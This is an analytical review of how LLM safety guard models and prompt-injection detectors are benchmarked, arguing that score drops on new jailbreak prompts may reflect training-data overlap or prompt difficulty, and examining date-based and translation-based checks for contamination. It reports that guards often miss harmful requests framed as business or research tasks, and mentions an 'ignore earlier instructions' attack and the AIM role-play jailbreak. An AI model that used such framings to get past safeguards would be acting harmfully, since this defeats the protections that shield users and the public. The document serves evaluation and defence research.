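*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets, including JailbreakBench, and on 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new prompts was only 33.8%. Young suggests that the guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on them.

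The accuracies are not directly comparable, because the two groups have very different shares of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts in Young's list of sources add up to 610 rather than the stated 510, but the counts in a later table of errors fit the stated totals. They imply 800 harmful and 500 harmless public prompts, against 135 harmful and 10 harmless new ones. With these counts, a guard that passed every prompt would be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones, a gap of more than 30 points, without having learned anything from either group.

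The paper doesn't report separate detection rates for new and public harmful prompts, but we can work them out to within a few points. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, and only ten of the 145 are harmless. So it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, and between 718 and 728 of the 800 public ones. The last two columns of the table below give the results of the same calculation for other guards.

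| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
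| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The mixture of prompts does not explain Qwen3Guard's result, because its detection rate falls by between 53 and 62 points, about as much as its accuracy. The mixture does explain almost all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported fall of 26.2 points, and that model may even have caught a slightly larger share of the new harmful prompts than of the public ones. ShieldGemma-9B's fall shrinks from 27.8 points to at most nine after accounting for the mixture.

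Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little their detection rate falls on new prompts, and on that basis prefers Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. This is bad advice, because a guard that detected no harmful prompts would show no fall at all. The detection rate on new prompts matters more than the size of the fall. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B detects about as many new harmful prompts as the 3.2 version and far more of the public ones, and it handled 88.0% of the harmless prompts correctly, compared with 65.7% for the 3.2 version. On these figures it is the better guard, despite its larger fall.

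### Overlap or difficulty?

Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B did much worse on the new prompts. The cause is less clear, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in much more than their date. JailbreakBench's harmful requests are blunt, while most of Young's new prompts present a request as academic research, a security audit or some other professional task. Some of the new prompts are arguably harmless. One that the study counts as harmful asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and a guard that lets it through may be applying a sensible policy. Young also wrote the prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and acknowledges that this could bias the result.

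Difficulty seems to matter a lot. Averaged over the guards, the error rate was 96.8% on the new prompts with a business framing and 76.6% on those with a research framing, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% across JailbreakBench's categories. But the guards were also wrong on 56.9% of a set of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 that had long been public, so publication alone probably doesn't make prompts easy to catch.

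LlamaGuard-3-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did about equally well on the public and new prompts. This is some evidence that the new prompts aren't simply harder, since harder prompts should lower every guard's score. The three guards whose scores fell the most may have trained on the public jailbreaks or similar prompts. The evidence is weak, however, because seven-eighths of the public harmful prompts come from jailbreak collections. A guard that handles long role-play prompts badly would do poorly on the public group for that reason, which could mask the greater difficulty of the new prompts.

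Young concedes that the study cannot prove contamination, and that a change in the kind of prompt could produce the same gap. That seems right. The difference *s* − *n* is large for the strongest guards, but we can't tell from the data how much of it comes from contamination and how much from the change in prompts.

### A detector that caught nothing on JailbreakBench

Protect AI's classifier is a prompt-injection detector. It scored perfectly on a test of only 50 synthetic prompts, but its F1 score on JailbreakBench was 0.000. *GuardNet* treats the drop as evidence of memorisation and as a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the detector's release.

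Protect AI didn't build its prompt-injection detector to catch jailbreaks. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks". *NEW to LLM Guard* explains that the company removed most jailbreaks from the training data because it wanted a separate classifier to handle them. The detector is also working as intended when it lets through JailbreakBench's plain requests, which are even further from its purpose because they don't try to override anybody's instructions.

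The age of the prompts doesn't explain the zero either. Fomin ran the same detector on AdvBench and HarmBench, which were both released before the detector, and it caught none of their 920 requests. Its success depends on the type of prompt, since it caught 73.6% of the jailbreak prompts in his collection and every attempt to extract a password.

Even the claim that JailbreakBench came later is doubtful. Protect AI's *Changelog* records that the company had added the detector to its software by 23 April 2024, at about the time JailbreakBench appeared. Many of the behaviours in JailbreakBench were older than the benchmark itself.

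Other filters show the same pattern. In the tests by Rawat and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught at most 2% of the prompts in nine of the twelve attack datasets. Those nine datasets were mostly plain harmful requests or requests rewritten by automated attacks. The filter caught 87% of a set of prompts that tell the model to ignore its instructions, and 79% of a set of handwritten jailbreaks. All twelve datasets were public, so their publication can't explain the difference.

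*GuardNet* also seems to have used a fixed threshold for Protect AI's detector, although it says that it ranks models by their best F1 score over a range of thresholds. On a test where half the requests are harmful, a detector can always reach 0.667 by flagging everything, so a full search could not have produced the reported score of 0.000. GuardNet's own score of 0.714, by contrast, depends on a threshold chosen using JailbreakBench's correct labels. At its best setting, it blocked 53% of the harmless requests and scored less than 0.05 above a filter that blocks everything.

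The perfect score on the 50 synthetic prompts is not good evidence of memorisation either. *GuardNet* says the language model that wrote them may have reproduced publicly known attacks, but doesn't count how many appear in the detector's training data. The prompts also include prompt injections, which the detector is designed to catch.

Protect AI's own figures better show how much performance the detector loses on new sources, because they measure it only on its intended task. On the evaluation set used in development, its recall was 99.94% and its precision 99.92%. On 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on, recall was still 99.74%, but precision fell to 91.59%. Together with the reported accuracies, these numbers imply that the false positive rate rose from about 0.1% to about 9%. Nearly all the extra errors were harmless prompts that the detector flagged, so the detection rate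 alone would not have shown the decline.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The cleanest way to measure the effect of overlap is to train the guard twice, with and without the overlapping prompts, and run both versions on the same benchmark. The difference between their scores on the overlapping prompts is *s* − *u*, and neither the difficulty of the prompts nor the share of harmless ones can distort it. Retraining doesn't always reveal an effect. *StepGuard* (2026) reports no systematic drop in scores after filtering the training data of its guard for AI agents.

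Outsiders can rarely retrain someone else's guard, so they have to compare its results on two groups of prompts. The groups should match in the kind of content the guard is meant to flag, the share of harmless prompts and the difficulty, and the threshold should stay the same. Of the results above, those from random and source-based splits are the best evidence that familiarity with a dataset raises scores, although a change in the type of attack explains part of each drop. Young's results combine possible overlap with a large change in style. The zero in *GuardNet* comes from a change of task.

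Difficulty is the hardest of these to match, and some tests make new prompts harder on purpose. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) evaluates detectors trained on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a prompt-injection dataset against several new test sets. One set paired attacks with harmless prompts written to look suspicious, and another had no such lookalikes. A poor result on the set with lookalikes could reflect either its novelty or its design, so the set without them is the better guide to how well the detectors generalise.

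A tester can avoid much of this confusion by changing one part of a prompt at a time. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), the stored prompts for one jailbreak all made the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so a detector could do well by recognising the request. The researchers therefore combined the attack's template with 850 different requests, and also tested the same requests without the final string. If a detector catches the stored prompts but misses the 850 new combinations, it has probably learned to recognise the request rather than the attack.

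The same approach would help answer Young's question. A tester could write each of JailbreakBench's behaviours both bluntly and in professional language, then do the same with an equal number of new behaviours. If the guard missed the professional versions of both old and new behaviours, the framing would be the problem. If it missed the new behaviours in both styles, overlap would be the more likely explanation.

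A second guard can serve as a control when matched prompts are not available. Suppose the control has seen neither the public prompts nor the new ones, and catches 80% of the public prompts and 50% of the new ones, while the guard being tested catches 95% and 50%. The new prompts are evidently harder, which would account for 30 points of the tested guard's 45-point drop. Overlap could then explain the other 15. This works only if the extra difficulty lowers both guards' scores by about the same amount and the control hasn't seen the public prompts, which is hard to check for most guard models.

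## Checking for overlap by release date

A guard model that does worse on new prompts may have been trained on the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Dates can sometimes rule out overlap without access to the training data, because text written after training ended cannot have been part of it. For example, a guard model whose training ended in March cannot have been trained on prompts written that June.

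### How the check works

The tester has to date both the defence and the prompts:

1. List every stage at which text could have entered the defence. For a guard model, these are the base model's pre-training, its fine-tuning and safety training, the guard's own labelled examples, and any data that the developer used to choose a threshold or pick among trained versions.
2. Find the cutoff of each stage, which is the date after which no text entered it. Call the latest of these dates *C*.
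3. For each test prompt, find the earliest date on which the prompt or a recognisable version of it existed. A translation takes the date of its original, and a borrowed behaviour takes the date of the dataset it came from. Call this date *r*.
4. Compare the two. If *r* is later than *C*, the defence cannot have trained on the prompt. If *r* is earlier, it could have.

An early date doesn't prove overlap, since most public text never enters any guard's labelled data. To also rule out that the guard is familiar with a prompt's source, the tester has to use the date of the source's oldest prompts.

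Developers rarely publish a data cutoff for every stage of training. If the model's weights are fixed, its release date is a safe substitute, because all training ended before then. Fewer prompts pass this stricter check, but the result doesn't depend on what the developer discloses.

### When the prompts first appeared

| Date | What came out | Later used in | Age by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Anthropic's red-team dialogues | MultiJail | 13 months |
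| 1 March 2023 | AIM, the role-play jailbreak | MultiJail and JailbreakBench | 7 and 13 months |
| March 2023 | OpenAI's report on GPT-4 | MultiJail | 7 months |
| 27 July 2023 | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | 8 months |
| October 2023 | MultiJail | | |
| February 2024 | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | 2 months |
| April 2024 | JailbreakBench | | |

The exact dates for AIM and AdvBench come from Chao and colleagues' leaderboard, which lists when each attack appeared. AdvBench has the same date as GCG.

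All of MultiJail's English prompts predate the benchmark, most by more than a year. Of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours, 45 are older than the benchmark and 55 are new.

Suppose a guard's last training stage ended on 31 December 2023. JailbreakBench was released after that date, but 18 of its 100 behaviours come from AdvBench, which had already been public for five months. Another 27 come from HarmBench or the Trojan Detection Challenge, and the challenge took place in 2023. Between 55 and 82 behaviours therefore pass the check, depending on how many of the 27 first appeared in HarmBench.

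A newer benchmark can also contain prompts that are older than its release date suggests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* recommends further work on GuidedBench, a 2025 set of harmful requests taken from existing benchmarks. Its makers kept only requests that modern models refuse when asked directly. That rule may favour requests that developers have already used in safety training.

Meta published Llama-2's weights on 18 July 2023, nine days before AdvBench came out. Unless Meta had private access to AdvBench, Llama-2 cannot have been trained on the 18 AdvBench behaviours in JailbreakBench, so overlap did not affect its 2024 results on them. The AIM jailbreak prompt, however, had been public for four and a half months when Llama-2 came out, and it failed against Llama-2 on all 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. Meta may have trained Llama-2 against AIM, but the release dates show only that this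 was possible.

### A defence paper that relies on dates

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, October 2025) uses release dates to defend its results. The paper tests protections against prompt injection in AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser. Its main defence, the Sanitizer, is an ordinary language model that rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious parts. The Sanitizer needs no extra training, so any overlap with the test data would have to be in the underlying model's training data.

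With GPT-4o as both agent and Sanitizer, attack success on the benchmark AgentDojo fell from 57.7% to zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say the benchmarks came out after the models' training cutoffs, "ruling out data contamination", which would mean GPT-4o had not learned AgentDojo's attacks in training. They used the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. The last column below shows the result of the stricter check.

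| Benchmark | Date given | Later than the stated cutoff? | Later than the model version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 29 February 2024 | Yes | No |
| InjecAgent | June 2024 | Yes | No |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 October 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The conclusion follows only for Agent Security Bench. OpenAI could have used the other two in fine-tuning or safety training between October 2023 and August 2024, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues give no dates for those stages. They also tested Llama 3.3 and list its cutoff as December 2023, but Meta released it in December 2024, after all three benchmarks had come out. They give no cutoff for the Qwen3 models they tested and no date for Tau-bench, a fourth benchmark they used.

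As a further check, they replaced the Sanitizer's model with GPT-4 Turbo and then with Llama 3.3, and attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 1%. They describe these models as older, but the cutoffs they list for them are later than GPT-4o's. GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff is April 2024, which is after the first version of AgentDojo's code appeared in February but before the June release date they give elsewhere. The replacement models are therefore weaker evidence than GPT-4o.

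Bhagwatkar and colleagues also say that the models could not have trained on the attack formats. This is very unlikely to be true, because one attack in Agent Security Bench tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and researchers were already writing about such attacks in 2022.

The dates only make it likely that the benchmarks were missing from the pre-training text of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. None of this shows that overlap occurred. The Sanitizer's poorer result on Agent Security Bench, where 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, is not evidence of overlap or its absence, because that benchmark forces the attacker's tools on the agent. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this feature, attack success without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

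Their most useful evidence on new attacks comes from a separate experiment, in which they wrote attacks for one part of AgentDojo and let another model adapt them to the defence. Attack success against the Sanitizer rose from zero to 30%. The models cannot have trained on these attacks, but the attacks were also designed to be harder, so the rise doesn't measure overlap.

### What a stated cutoff leaves out

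A developer's "knowledge cutoff" usually indicates how recent the model's facts are. It applies to pre-training, but jailbreak prompts paired with the correct response are more likely to enter the training data later, during safety training.

Guard models can change even faster. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a jailbreak detector that retrains every week on recent prompts, using its own verdicts as labels. Retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Because the training cutoff of such a detector changes every week, a test result means little without the date of the version tested.

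Developers also update models without changing their names. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe an early example in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*. On a language test from 2016, the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 12.5 F1 points higher than the November 2022 version. The test was older than both versions, so we can't tell from the dates whether the newer one had trained on it or had simply improved. Testers can avoid part of the problem by using a dated version, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

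Publication dates can also be too late, because some people have the prompts before publication. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic released 38,961 attacks that people had made on its models. For Anthropic's models, the date that matters is when the company collected these dialogues. OpenAI likewise had the prompts in its GPT-4 report before anyone else, and Deng and colleagues used 15 of them to test OpenAI's models. Outsiders can rarely find out what a company did with such material, or with the JailbreakBench artifacts that some companies received early.

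Web access is another problem. A model that can search the internet during a test may find the prompts there, whatever its cutoff.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

When the strict check fails, researchers often use a weaker one. They split a benchmark into items released before and after the model's training cutoff and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the model does worse on the later items, they take this as a sign that it trained on the earlier ones.

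Ravaut and colleagues review several such studies. One found that language models were much more likely to beat a trivial baseline on datasets released before the models' training cutoff than on later ones. Another found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on programming problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only if the problems were older than the cutoff. A third, however, found that scores on code can rise after the cutoff.

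As with Young's public and new prompts, a difference in difficulty can distort the comparison. These invented detection rates show how it can imitate an effect of overlap or hide one:

| Case | Old prompts, if the guard had never seen them | Old prompts, as measured | New prompts | Measured drop | Real effect of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, equal difficulty | 80% | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 10 points |
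| No overlap, harder new prompts | 80% | 80% | 70% | 10 points | None |
| Overlap, easier new prompts | 80% | 90% | 90% | None | 10 points |

The measured drop is the same in the first two cases, and the third would pass as a clean result.

Language also changes over time, and some tests for training data wrongly register this change as overlap. Ravaut and colleagues describe an experiment on tests that compare older and newer Wikipedia text to determine whether a model trained on a given text. The experimenters replaced the older text with passages that the model had never trained on. The tests still distinguished these passages from the newer text with an AUC of 0.7, although the model had trained on neither.

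Jailbreaks change quickly too. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. New styles of attack probably explain much of this. But Piet and colleagues drew many of the jailbreaks from archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, favouring those with the most votes, so a popular template could appear in more than one month's data. The early test months probably shared more templates with the training data than the later ones did. The rise therefore reflects both new styles and declining overlap, and the prompts' dates alone don't separate the two.

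### The same material, asked in two ways

Whether accuracy drops after the cutoff can depend on how the questions are worded. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published between May 2023 and June 2025. They tested eight models with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025. On average, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the cutoff. If the models had benefited from training on the older papers, they should have done worse on the newer ones.

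Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.8 points for this rise. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because they treat the results as independent even though all the models answered the same questions. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier and could hide a drop.

They then blanked out words in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one set of papers and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three others on a second set. But filling in a missing word is a different task from solving a problem, so the two tests differ in more than wording.

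Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems released after their training cutoffs. When a model rewrote 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked, there was no longer a clear drop. Zhang and colleagues present this as a reason to distrust date comparisons. It also suggests that the original drop came at least partly from the models' familiarity with the wording of older problems, because a simple difference in difficulty should have survived the rewriting. However, the rewriting may have changed the difficulty of some problems more than others.

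Rewriting had less effect on GPT-4o mini's answers to multiple-choice questions about news events. The model's accuracy fell by 7.6 points after the cutoff with the original wording and by 5.0 points with the new wording. A model can't know about events that happened after its training, so some of that drop would occur even if no test questions had leaked.

Zhang and colleagues warn that contamination can be present even without a drop. They chose 40 papers from the public training data of the model OLMo 2 and estimated which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but for only 17.5% of the newly written ones. The sample is small, and the experiment measured influence rather than accuracy. Still, it suggests that a model can train on a text and show little sign of it when the question uses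 different words.

If paraphrasing weakens the drop in performance after a training cutoff, a tester could paraphrase JailbreakBench's behaviours, find no difference between old and new ones, and wrongly conclude that the guard had never trained on the old ones.

### A date split and a private codebase

Dozono, Engesser and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, compared a date split with a private test. They tested five language models on finding 100 security flaws from open-source projects and 35 from a commercial product whose code is not public. F1 was about 20 points lower on the private code, and average precision fell from 56% to 34%.

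Dozono and colleagues also split the open-source flaws by the year of their public record, with 81 from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 or later. F1 was lower on the later flaws for all five models, by 13 points on average, but the difference was statistically significant only for o3-mini. GPT-4o and o3-mini also found a significantly smaller share of the later flaws. The researchers call the split inconclusive.

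The split could hardly have been conclusive. With only 19 later flaws, GPT-4o's detection rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The "new" group also starts too early, in January 2023, while the models' cutoffs run from October 2023 to October 2024. Eighteen of its 19 flaws have records from 2023, before the cutoffs of both Claude models in the study. Most of 2023 also falls before the other three models' cutoffs. The split therefore largely compares older public flaws with newer ones that the models could also have seen.

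Even with a correct dividing line, a model may have trained on flawed code before anybody reported the flaw, as Dozono and colleagues point out themselves. The record of a flaw appears after the code, sometimes long after. Similarly, a model may have trained on the prompts in a recent benchmark if those prompts are old.

The drop on private code is larger, but overlap may not explain all of it. The private flaws come from a single product and include a higher share of access-control flaws. GPT-4o's F1 on that type fell from 0.80 to 0.45, while on injection flaws it rose from 0.63 to 0.67. The private set has only ten injection flaws, so that rise may be chance. Dozono and colleagues rightly treat the result as a case study. The result is a good reason to distrust scores on public code, but it doesn't show how many of the 20 points come from training on that code.

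### What dates can still show in December 2026

MultiJail is now more than three years old, and JailbreakBench more than two and a half. Developers training a model in 2026 could have used every prompt in both benchmarks at any stage. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, from September 2026, still counts JailbreakBench's behaviours among the widely used test sets, but the benchmark's release date can no longer rule out overlap with current models' training data.

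Splitting JailbreakBench by the age of its behaviours no longer helps to check newer models for overlap. The split was informative for models that finished training after the older datasets came out but before April 2024. For models trained since then, both the older and newer behaviours were already public.

Release dates can still show when a claim that test data is new needs more evidence. *GuardNet*, from June 2026, describes JailbreakBench's 200 requests as "previously unseen examples for all evaluated classifiers" but gives no training dates. The GuardNet detector came out more than two years after the benchmark, so its developers would need to compare the requests with its training data to support that claim. The paper also tests Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which both came out after JailbreakBench, later in 2024.

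Older defences are still useful because they predate newer benchmarks. The original Llama Guard's weights date from 2023, so it cannot have trained on the 55 behaviours that Chao and colleagues wrote for JailbreakBench, unless someone shared them privately. It could therefore serve as a control for a newer guard, if a tester runs both guards on those 55 behaviours and on newly written ones. But Llama Guard may be too weak to show how much harder the new behaviours are, because if it misses most of the old ones, its score can't drop much further.

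For current models, the strict check works only with prompts written after the model's release. Even those lose their value once they are public, because the developer can train the next version on them.

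## Checking for overlap with other languages

When release dates can't rule out overlap, a tester can translate the prompts. If a guard model learned to recognize English test prompts by their wording, it should do worse on faithful translations. MultiJail's parallel prompts suit this check because they make the same request in each language, whereas Young's public and new prompts made different requests.

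### A paired test

Suppose a tester runs a guard on MultiJail's 315 prompts in English and then in Bengali. These invented results sort the prompts by what the guard did in each language:

| | Blocked in Bengali | Missed in Bengali | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked in English | 250 | 40 | 290 |
| Missed in English | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Total | 258 | 57 | 315 |

The detection rate on the 315 prompts falls 10.2 points, from 92.1% in English to 81.9% in Bengali. The size of the fall depends only on the 48 prompts with different results in the two languages. Of these, 40 were detected only in English and 8 only in Bengali, so the fall is (40 − 8) / 315.

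McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain it. If the guard did equally well in both languages, those 48 prompts should split roughly 24 to 24. Let *b* be the number blocked only in English and *c* the number blocked only in Bengali. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 8)² / 48 ≈ 21.3.

The statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance about one time in 20, and 21.3 about four times in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 6 to 14 points.

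Comparing two unrelated sets of prompts, as *SEALGuard* did, is much weaker, because the sets can differ in more than language.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports a paired comparison on JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours in English and 11 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 of the 100 behaviours in English but only 74 in Turkish, and the drop was statistically significant in nine of the 11 languages. We can check the Turkish result from these totals alone. The model answered only six behaviours in English, so there are at most six that it answered in English but refused in Turkish, and McNemar's statistic must be at least 20² / 32 = 12.5.

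This gap between English and Turkish is not enough to show that the benchmark overlaps with the training data. Llama 3.1 came out a few months after JailbreakBench, so its developers could have trained it on the English behaviours. But the model may be worse at refusing requests in Turkish whether or not it was trained on the English versions.

### The missing control

To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs prompts that the defence cannot have seen. They should be new, unpublished requests of the same kind, and the same translators should translate them in the same way. The detection rates might then look like this:

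| Prompts | English | Translation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, public | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| New, unpublished | 85% | 78% | 7 points |

Judging by the new prompts, translation alone seems to lower this guard's score by about 7 points. The score falls by 15 points on the old prompts, and exposure to the English text might explain the 8-point difference.

Comparing the columns gives the same 8-point difference. The guard does 10 points better on the old prompts than on the new ones in English, but only 2 points better in translation. If the new prompts were simply harder, the gap should have stayed at about 10 points in translation.

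The control could help explain results like Young's, which cover only English. Qwen3Guard's detection rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. If somebody translated both groups and the gap stayed that large, difficulty would become a more likely explanation, whereas a much smaller gap would make overlap more likely.

The 8 points are only an estimate. If 20% of the old prompts and 15% of the new ones get different results in the two languages, the margin of error with 315 prompts in each group is about 6 points. With only 100 new prompts, it rises to about 9, and the true difference could be zero. The calculation also assumes that translation would lower the guard's score equally on both groups if it had seen neither. Translation may lower the score less on blunt old prompts than on new ones in professional language, which would hide an effect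 of overlap.

### How an exposed defence can pass

The check can also miss overlap completely. Let *g* be the ordinary cost of translation, and let *x* and *y* be the number of points that exposure to the English prompts adds to the detection rate in English and in translation. The old prompts then fall by *g* + *x* − *y* and the new ones by *g*, so the difference between the two falls is

*x* − *y*.

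The check detects only the part of the benefit from exposure that does not carry over from English to the other language. If exposure raises a guard's score on the old prompts by 10 points in both languages, that score might fall from 95% in English to 88% in the other language, while its score on the new prompts falls from 85% to 78%. Both scores fall by 7 points, so the guard passes the check despite the exposure.

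Training on an English prompt may well help a guard recognize the Bengali translation if the guard is built on a multilingual model, which may process both versions in much the same way. This is even more likely if the developer translated the training data, as PolyGuard's developers did, because the guard may then have trained on the Bengali version too. Ahmed and colleagues treated MultiJail's Bengali prompts as unseen, although Reflex-Guard may have trained on some of the English originals.

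Leaving any part of a prompt in English weakens the check further. In MultiJail's intentional setting, Deng and colleagues attached the English text of the AIM jailbreak to every translated request. A guard trained to recognise AIM could block all ten versions from that text alone, so a tester should use the translated requests without AIM.

### Experiments with translated tests

How often an exposed defence would pass depends on how much of the benefit of exposure transfers between languages. Researchers have measured this transfer for knowledge and reasoning tests, mostly by training a model on a translated test and then giving it the English original.

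An early example comes from Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They translated MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, into Chinese and trained Llama 2 models on the translation for 16 passes. The 7B model's accuracy on the English test rose from 45.3% to 91.1% when they translated only the questions, and to 74.3% when they also translated the answer options. The untranslated options probably account for part of the larger gain. Ordinary text matching would miss the fully translated questions.

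Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, ran a broader version with two multilingual models, three tests and seven languages. They trained a separate model on each translated test, for 36 passes, and compared it with the original model and one trained on the English test. These are the accuracies on the English tests:

| Model and test | Original model | Trained on English test | Trained on translation, lowest | Trained on translation, highest |
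|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 63.8% | 98.0% | 65.3% (German) | 80.6% (Spanish) |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC Challenge | 60.8% | 91.6% | 46.2% (Korean) | 79.9% (Italian) |
| LLaMA3-8B, MathQA | 42.0% | 97.8% | 81.7% (Korean) | 95.1% (French) |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MMLU | 60.1% | 97.9% | 62.0% (Korean) | 77.5% (Spanish) |
| Qwen1.5-7B, ARC Challenge | 64.2% | 97.0% | 52.6% (Korean) | 84.0% (Chinese) |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MathQA | 39.0% | 95.6% | 77.0% (Japanese) | 90.4% (French) |

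Accuracy rose in 35 of the 42 cases. All seven drops were on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translations, which LLaMA3-8B itself had produced, caused the drops.

On MMLU, training on a translation of the test gave between 4% and 49% of the gain from training on the English test. On MathQA it gave between 67% and 95%, perhaps because most of the answers are numbers, which look the same in every language. European languages tended to help more than Asian ones on MMLU. The seven languages did not include Bengali, Swahili or the other low-resource languages in MultiJail.

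Yao and colleagues then tried three detectors that look for signs that a model has memorised the English text. One flagged only 1 of the 42 models trained on translations. At its 5% threshold, about two false alarms are expected, so even that result may be chance. The other two detectors did no better on these models.

The opposite direction matters more for the translation check, since most harmful prompts in training data are in English. Yao and colleagues found that the LLaMA model trained on the English MMLU scored 98.0% in English but averaged only 52.0% across the test's language versions, a fall of 46 points. The original model scored 63.8% in English, so even if it had only guessed in every other language, it would have fallen by only about 39 points. At least some of the extra fall must therefore come from training on the test, and a tester with a suitable control would have noticed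 it.

(Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, cite Yao's study as evidence that training on an English test raises scores on its translations. Its main experiment shows the reverse, that training on translations raises the English score.)

### The Arabic study

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, varied the dose. They fine-tuned four models on a fixed set of English examples and added 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test's questions in Arabic. Accuracy on the English version of MMLU rose with every increase:

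| Model | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 28.4% |

At the full dose, the gains run from 2.8 to 11.3 points, within the range of 1.4 to 17.4 points that Yao and colleagues found on MMLU. Gemma's results are weak evidence about memorisation, because guessing gives 25% on a test with four options. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a higher dose also meant more training overall, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on the format. A fairer comparison would replace the Arabic test questions with the same number of other Arabic questions.

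Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage it receives with the question. Llama and Gemma improved steadily, while Qwen dipped at the 10% dose before improving. Mistral's score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.302 to 0.455 at the 10% dose, then fell to 0.114 at the full dose. Memorising a question helps less when the passage already supplies the answer.

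Abbas and colleagues also look for exposure by counting how often a model picks the same option in English, Arabic and French, on the theory that a model that has memorised a question will be unusually consistent. Gemma's agreement rose from 27.4% with no exposure to the Arabic test questions to 85.1% with exposure to all of them. But its accuracy in English was only 28.4%, so it apparently gave the same wrong answer in all three languages on more than half of the questions. This could happen if it had come to favour one answer letter. A guard that blocked every message would also give the same result in every language, so agreement alone is poor evidence of overlap. Abbas and colleagues call the method a diagnostic rather than proof that a model trained on the test.

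### No direct test on safety prompts

No comparable experiment on safety prompts seems to have been published. The result is hard to predict from knowledge tests, where the model has to remember which of several answers is right. A guard only has to learn that a prompt is harmful, and that label is the same in every language, so the benefit of seeing a prompt in one language might carry over more easily to others. But a good multilingual guard may already block most of the prompts, in which case exposure would add little.

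*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examines how, in machine translation, training on one language pair can raise scores on an unseen pair with the same target text. This is partly similar to the guard's case, because the input changes language but the correct output doesn't. However, a translation model has much more to memorise, because its output is a whole sentence rather than a label.

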